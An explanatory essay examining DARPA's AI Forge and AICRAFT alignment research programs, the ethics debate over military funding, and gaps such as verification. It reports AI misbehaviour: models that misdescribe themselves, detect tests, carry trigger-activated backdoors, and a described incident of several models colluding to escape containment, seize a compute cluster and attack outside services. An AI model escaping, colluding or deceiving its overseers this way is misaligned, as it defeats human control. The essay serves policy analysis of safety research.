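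AICRAFT may be the first DARPA project to recruit people as alignment researchers and let them choose the research question, which is a narrower claim but easier to defend.

### The dispute over taking the money

AE Studio advertised the project on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. One commenter, who described themselves as strongly anti-war, said the post did not belong there. They argued that militaries are the worst actors to help because they deliberately build dangerous AI, so aligning a system with a military's wishes makes it a better weapon. They compared the post to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. They also accused the United States of violating international law in Iran and Venezuela, and said AI needs firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and lawful conduct.

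This objection assumes that the main danger comes from what the people in charge want. Most alignment research deals with a different danger, that a system will do something its developers and users did not want. A technique that reduces this danger can increase the other. For example, a drone that reliably follows orders is less likely to attack the wrong target by accident, but it is also more useful to a commander who gives an unlawful order. The weight of the objection therefore depends partly on how often one expects such orders.

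A defender of the project replied that AICRAFT is basic research, in the same budget category (6.1) as grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), so anyone who rejects it should reject all basic research on alignment. That follows only if the type of research matters and not who pays for it or why. The argument has some merit, since the Pentagon can read a published paper whoever funded it. But AE Studio had promoted AICRAFT partly by saying that the military needs AI to be reliable before deploying it. The company also asked for ideas that would otherwise go untested. If it found them, participants could take more credit for any benefits but would also bear more responsibility for any military use.

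Another defender argued that the Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and that those systems will be less aligned if the researchers refuse. On this account, the objector cared more about avoiding complicity than about what would happen. The argument requires that the researchers' help would not lead the military to use AI sooner or more widely. Yet the same defender said that the Pentagon has a strong incentive to solve alignment because it *cannot* deploy systems that behave unpredictably or pursue hidden objectives. If that is true, unsolved alignment problems are holding back military AI, and solving them would speed it up.

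A weaker version of the argument can still hold. Officials might deploy a system they wrongly believe is reliable, and better tests could stop them. This supports research on detecting hidden behavior more strongly than research on making models obey.

The second defender was too quick to dismiss the call for AI with moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. DARPA's own ITM program has funded methods for making a language model give more weight to fairness or moral desert. It is harder to decide whose principles a military system should follow, and what it should do when they conflict with an order.

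Another reader asked who would decide whether to expand the program, and whether those people cared about making current language models more reliable or about controlling systems smarter than humans. AE Studio said it was evaluating the proposals, but did not say who would decide on expansion or what they thought about alignment.

Another reader pointed out that AE Studio had promised participants a final report but had not mentioned data or code, which are often the most valuable results. The reader asked whether AE Studio, the researcher or the US government would own the work, and what a researcher would have to do to publish it. Nobody answered in the discussion, though the subcontracts may have settled it later. The answer also affects the ethical argument, because the comparison with NSF grants is much more persuasive if everyone can read and use the results. If AE Studio or the government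 can keep them private, the Pentagon could benefit from a safety technique that other developers never see.

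## Do DARPA's programs address risks from advanced general-purpose AI?

AICRAFT was a trial with room for six researchers. AI Forge, which DARPA opened to universities in June 2026, is much larger. Its list of research problems includes several that alignment researchers have studied for years. DARPA wants them solved so that the military can rely on AI in its missions. The list does not cover how a whole society might lose control of AI.

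### DARPA's position before 2025

From 2018, DARPA put more than $2 billion into AI through its AI Next campaign. It followed this with AI Forward, a search for research directions that would make AI trustworthy. About 200 people from companies, universities and government attended two workshops in summer 2023. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* lists three priorities: a theory of what AI systems can and cannot do, engineering methods with predictable results, and better teamwork between people and AI. The workshops informed small exploratory projects, which had 18 months to show whether an idea was feasible.

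Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, explained the agency's thinking in a DefenseScoop interview, *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*. It appeared the same week in 2023 that more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Turek raised two problems that alignment researchers would recognize. A system can misunderstand a goal because it lacks the context to know which ways of reaching it have bad side effects, and developers find out what a large model can do only after they have built it. He compared the second problem to building a bridge, driving trucks over it, and rebuilding it differently each time it falls down. But the dangers he described in the interview came from people: rival countries that might deploy such models sooner, and propagandists and fraudsters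 who could automate their work.

A year later, in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek said his office wanted "AI that we can bet our lives on". He doubted that simply making language models larger would produce human-level intelligence, but he had never been less certain about the right technical approach. He therefore wanted DARPA to hedge by doing some research for the case where language models do become broadly intelligent. He asked what the Defense Department would need from such systems and how to evaluate them for critical decisions, but not what would happen if people could not control them.

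### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

DARPA's instructions changed in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan told it to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly known as the AI Safety Institute. In a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, the AI Action Plan says developers often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake.

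Elsewhere in the plan, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House says that slow adoption, caused partly by distrust, is holding AI back, and it calls for a "try-first" culture. DARPA's program fits this argument well because people adopt a technology sooner if they have reason to trust it.

Six weeks before the plan came out, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed a similar program. DARPA and NSF would jointly lead a consortium of universities, government bodies and AI companies, and the companies would provide access to their models. Kraprayoon wrote the memo during a fellowship in AI safety policy, and suggested that DARPA study how to eliminate risks from "rogue agents". The White House may not have used the memo, but it shows that people worried about AI safety were asking for roughly this kind of program.

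In January 2026, DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. It published the resulting 15 challenges that June in its *AI Forge* report and plans to revise them every six months.

### Who runs it and who can apply

DARPA leads AI Forge with NSF as co-lead, and CAISI advises on the research agenda. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles calls for proposals and contracts. A governing council chooses which teams may present at a "Pitch Day", then selects the winners, who have 12 months to do the work. According to *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides by program manager Marge (2026), the frontier companies serve as a scientific advisory board. The companies offer computing power and model credits, and get early access to software and a pool of talent.

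In *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle. The cap covers salaries and overhead but not computing.

Only US universities and military academies can apply, and each may submit one proposal on one challenge per cycle. An alignment group at a large university must therefore first compete for that slot with colleagues in security, robotics and other fields. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Independent alignment nonprofits cannot apply. GovSignals says teams may include subcontractors and consultants if Riverside Research approves, so a nonprofit could probably join that way, but it would need a university to adopt its idea and lead the project. These rules shut out some of the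 people AICRAFT tried to reach, since much alignment research happens outside universities.

Access to models may also limit the research. In the first cycle, teams use models and computing through the cloud. Credits for a commercial model normally let a team query the model but not inspect its internal workings. A team tracing the causes of a model's behavior may therefore have to study an openly available model and hope the results apply to stronger ones.

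The rules on publication are better for alignment research. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so other developers could use a safety technique that the Pentagon paid for. When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, it did not say whether other developers could use the results.

DARPA has not named the eight companies in its report or in Marge's slides, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Pentagon restriction on a company affected its part in the program. In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge* describes the first cycle as closed, so awards may have followed, but no list of winners appears to be public.

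### How the 15 challenges compare with alignment research

The challenges divide equally among interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Many correspond to a problem in alignment research.

| Problem in alignment research | What DARPA wants universities to develop |
|---|---|
| Goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization | Models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask a person when the stakes are high |
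| Models that give wrong accounts of themselves | Automated explanations, with continuous checks on whether they are true |
| Agents whose learned goals differ from the operator's | Containment that does not assume the agent is trustworthy |
| Models that recognize when they are in a test | Tests that keep changing, with probes for deception and drifting goals |
| Overseeing work that exceeds human expertise | AI-assisted review of scientific results, and ways to test the reviewers |
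| Hidden behavior that a trigger sets off | Training that tolerates some poisoned data, and tests for its effects |

AI Forge goes well beyond DARPA's earlier programs. In XAI, an explanation succeeded if it helped the user, but DARPA now warns that automated explanations can be fluent and false. The monitors in Assured Autonomy checked for fog or a covered camera, while in AI Forge DARPA asks researchers to plan for an agent with the wrong goals, which is AI control in the narrow sense.

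DARPA wants models to detect when they are uncertain and to stop and ask for guidance, which only partly addresses the problem of wrong goals. In the earlier hospital example, the software learned to treat noisy patients first. If its records cover only patients B and D, the severity rule and the noise rule both fit. A cautious system could retain both rules. When patient A arrived, badly hurt but quiet, the rules would conflict and the system would ask a nurse. That would prevent this case of goal misgeneralization.

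But if the records cover all four patients, only the noise rule fits, so the system detects no uncertainty and sends A to the back of the line without asking anyone. Awareness of uncertainty helps when the training data fit more than one goal, but not when they consistently point to the wrong one, as in goal misspecification. In that case, someone would have to notice that the records were misleading.

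### What the challenges leave out

DARPA justifies AI Forge by the needs of military missions, including the need for AI systems to act at a pace that "exceeds traditional human oversight". Alignment researchers would consider the loss of oversight a danger in itself. DARPA treats the speed as a requirement and asks for automated ways to correct the system while it runs. These may be better than a human supervisor who is always too late, but they depend on the correcting software to recognize what the operator would have wanted.

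The challenge on continual learning shows DARPA's priorities most clearly. Continual learning systems keep learning from new data after people start to use them. DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, arguing that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. Most of the risks it describes come from an enemy feeding the system bad data.

A system can also pick up a different goal without an adversary, because its new experiences reward something its developers did not intend. Assured Autonomy's engineers could keep updating their guarantees because a computer could check whether the system met their requirements. It is much harder to recheck a general-purpose model's goals every time it learns something.

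In the report, DARPA discusses risks from particular AI systems, or groups of systems, that someone has deployed, but never loss of control at the scale of society. It says the research should lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", and it asks for limits on an automated scientist that shows "rogue behavior". It also refers to catastrophic failures, such as an enemy manipulating a group of AI agents. DARPA sets no challenge on competition that leads developers to neglect safety, or on many AI systems gradually taking over decisions from people.

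One can defend this omission on the grounds that DARPA funds technology, and a method that contains a dangerous agent on a military network might also work inside an AI company. The companies and agencies at the January workshop also had to agree on the list, and they were unlikely to agree on whether AI development is moving too fast.

Even so, a project's purpose affects when its researchers can stop. If they are supporting a mission, they can stop once the safeguards are good enough for the system about to be used. But when AI is progressing rapidly, society needs safeguards that improve at least as fast as the models do, and none of the 15 challenges has that as a target.

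### Autonomous research and the second cycle

Rapid progress became a more pressing concern during 2026. In his August slides, Marge listed "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, among the highlights of that February's releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. He included no warning about it in the slides.

The second list of challenges comes closer to the risks from advanced general-purpose AI. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, including one to "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". The AI control group's guiding question is whether people can keep effective authority over agents as missions change and "automated AI capabilities grow". The first report treated automated science mainly as something to evaluate and contain. The new challenge's title could cover a chemistry robot as well as an AI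 system that designs its successor, but the guiding question suggests that DARPA at least has growing AI capabilities in mind.

DARPA also added a fourth research area, AI assurance. Teams will study how to verify scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise, and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. No title in the new list mentions continual learning, though the assurance work would apply to it. The standards center, which now helps to shape the program, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

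### Outside assessments

Policy institutes mostly welcomed the assignment that the White House's AI Action Plan gave DARPA in 2025. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said each of the plan's actions on interpretability seemed useful for the security of frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called AI's opacity a serious national security risk and praised the plan for investing in research on it. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) was more critical and listed interpretability among the plan's gaps. Since the White House had just ordered a program on that subject, the criticism is fair only if it means the program was too small. All three were judging a short instruction, almost a year before DARPA published any challenges.

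Supporters within the alignment field hoped AI Forge would carry alignment research into government and military systems. It could, but DARPA's stated hypothesis is that research in these areas will "accelerate the adoption" of AI by industry and federal agencies. If the agency judges projects by adoption, a team that shows a system is too dangerous to use has produced an unwelcome result. DARPA could reply that it also wants evidence for the officials who certify systems, and that good evidence lets them refuse certification. How much this protects against premature use depends on whether those officials are free to refuse when commanders want the system quickly.

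A different weakness, from a safety engineering standpoint, is that a one-year project is more likely to produce another monitor or test than a theory of how an AI system's parts behave and combine. Engineers can trust a new bridge because they have that knowledge of its parts, and Turek wanted AI to reach the same point. DARPA's new assurance challenges partly meet this objection because they focus on what justifies trust in a system for a particular mission, as safety engineers do. But a general-purpose model can still do many things outside that mission, and an assurance case for one use provides little evidence about them.

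The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has made the most direct request for DARPA to do more. Its 2026 report responds to a letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP is unsure how much automated research will speed up progress, but takes three risks seriously: new weapons that arrive before defenses, too much power in one company, and loss of control. As evidence for the risk of losing control, it describes an incident in July 2026, a month after DARPA published its challenges. Several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

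The containment research in AI Forge is relevant to an incident like that. But IFP wants a separate DARPA program on verification, meaning ways for companies or countries to check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. For example, a meter on a data center's power supply might show what kind of work its chips are doing. An inspector might also rerun a small sample of that work to check it against what the owner declared. DARPA would build complete prototypes that reveal as little private information as possible and are hard to cheat.

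IFP cites a precedent from DARPA's history, Project Vela, which developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. By IFP's optimistic estimate, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI. Verification is the clearest gap in DARPA's work on advanced AI. Better models alone cannot close this gap, because an agreement can fail even if every model does what its developer wants.

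One objection is that verification would make it easier to slow AI down and lose its benefits. IFP replies that without verification, governments would have only blunt options, such as shutting down data centers, while good verification would let them restrict only the most dangerous work. This is persuasive if the technology works. A system that a rival could secretly defeat might be worse than none, because it would give the honest side false confidence. IFP therefore also wants teams to compete to break the prototypes.

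### How much money is involved?

DARPA promises "several" AI Forge awards a year but has not published a total budget. Ten awards a year at the first cycle's cap would cost $15 million, plus computing. ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, or about $77 million at $1.30 to the pound. At that rate of awards, DARPA would take around five years to spend as much on AI Forge. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which has to evaluate frontier models as well as support research.

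The Pentagon spends far more on using AI than AI Forge is likely to spend on making it safe. One of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies is worth up to $200 million, enough to fund more than 130 AI Forge projects at the maximum amount per project.
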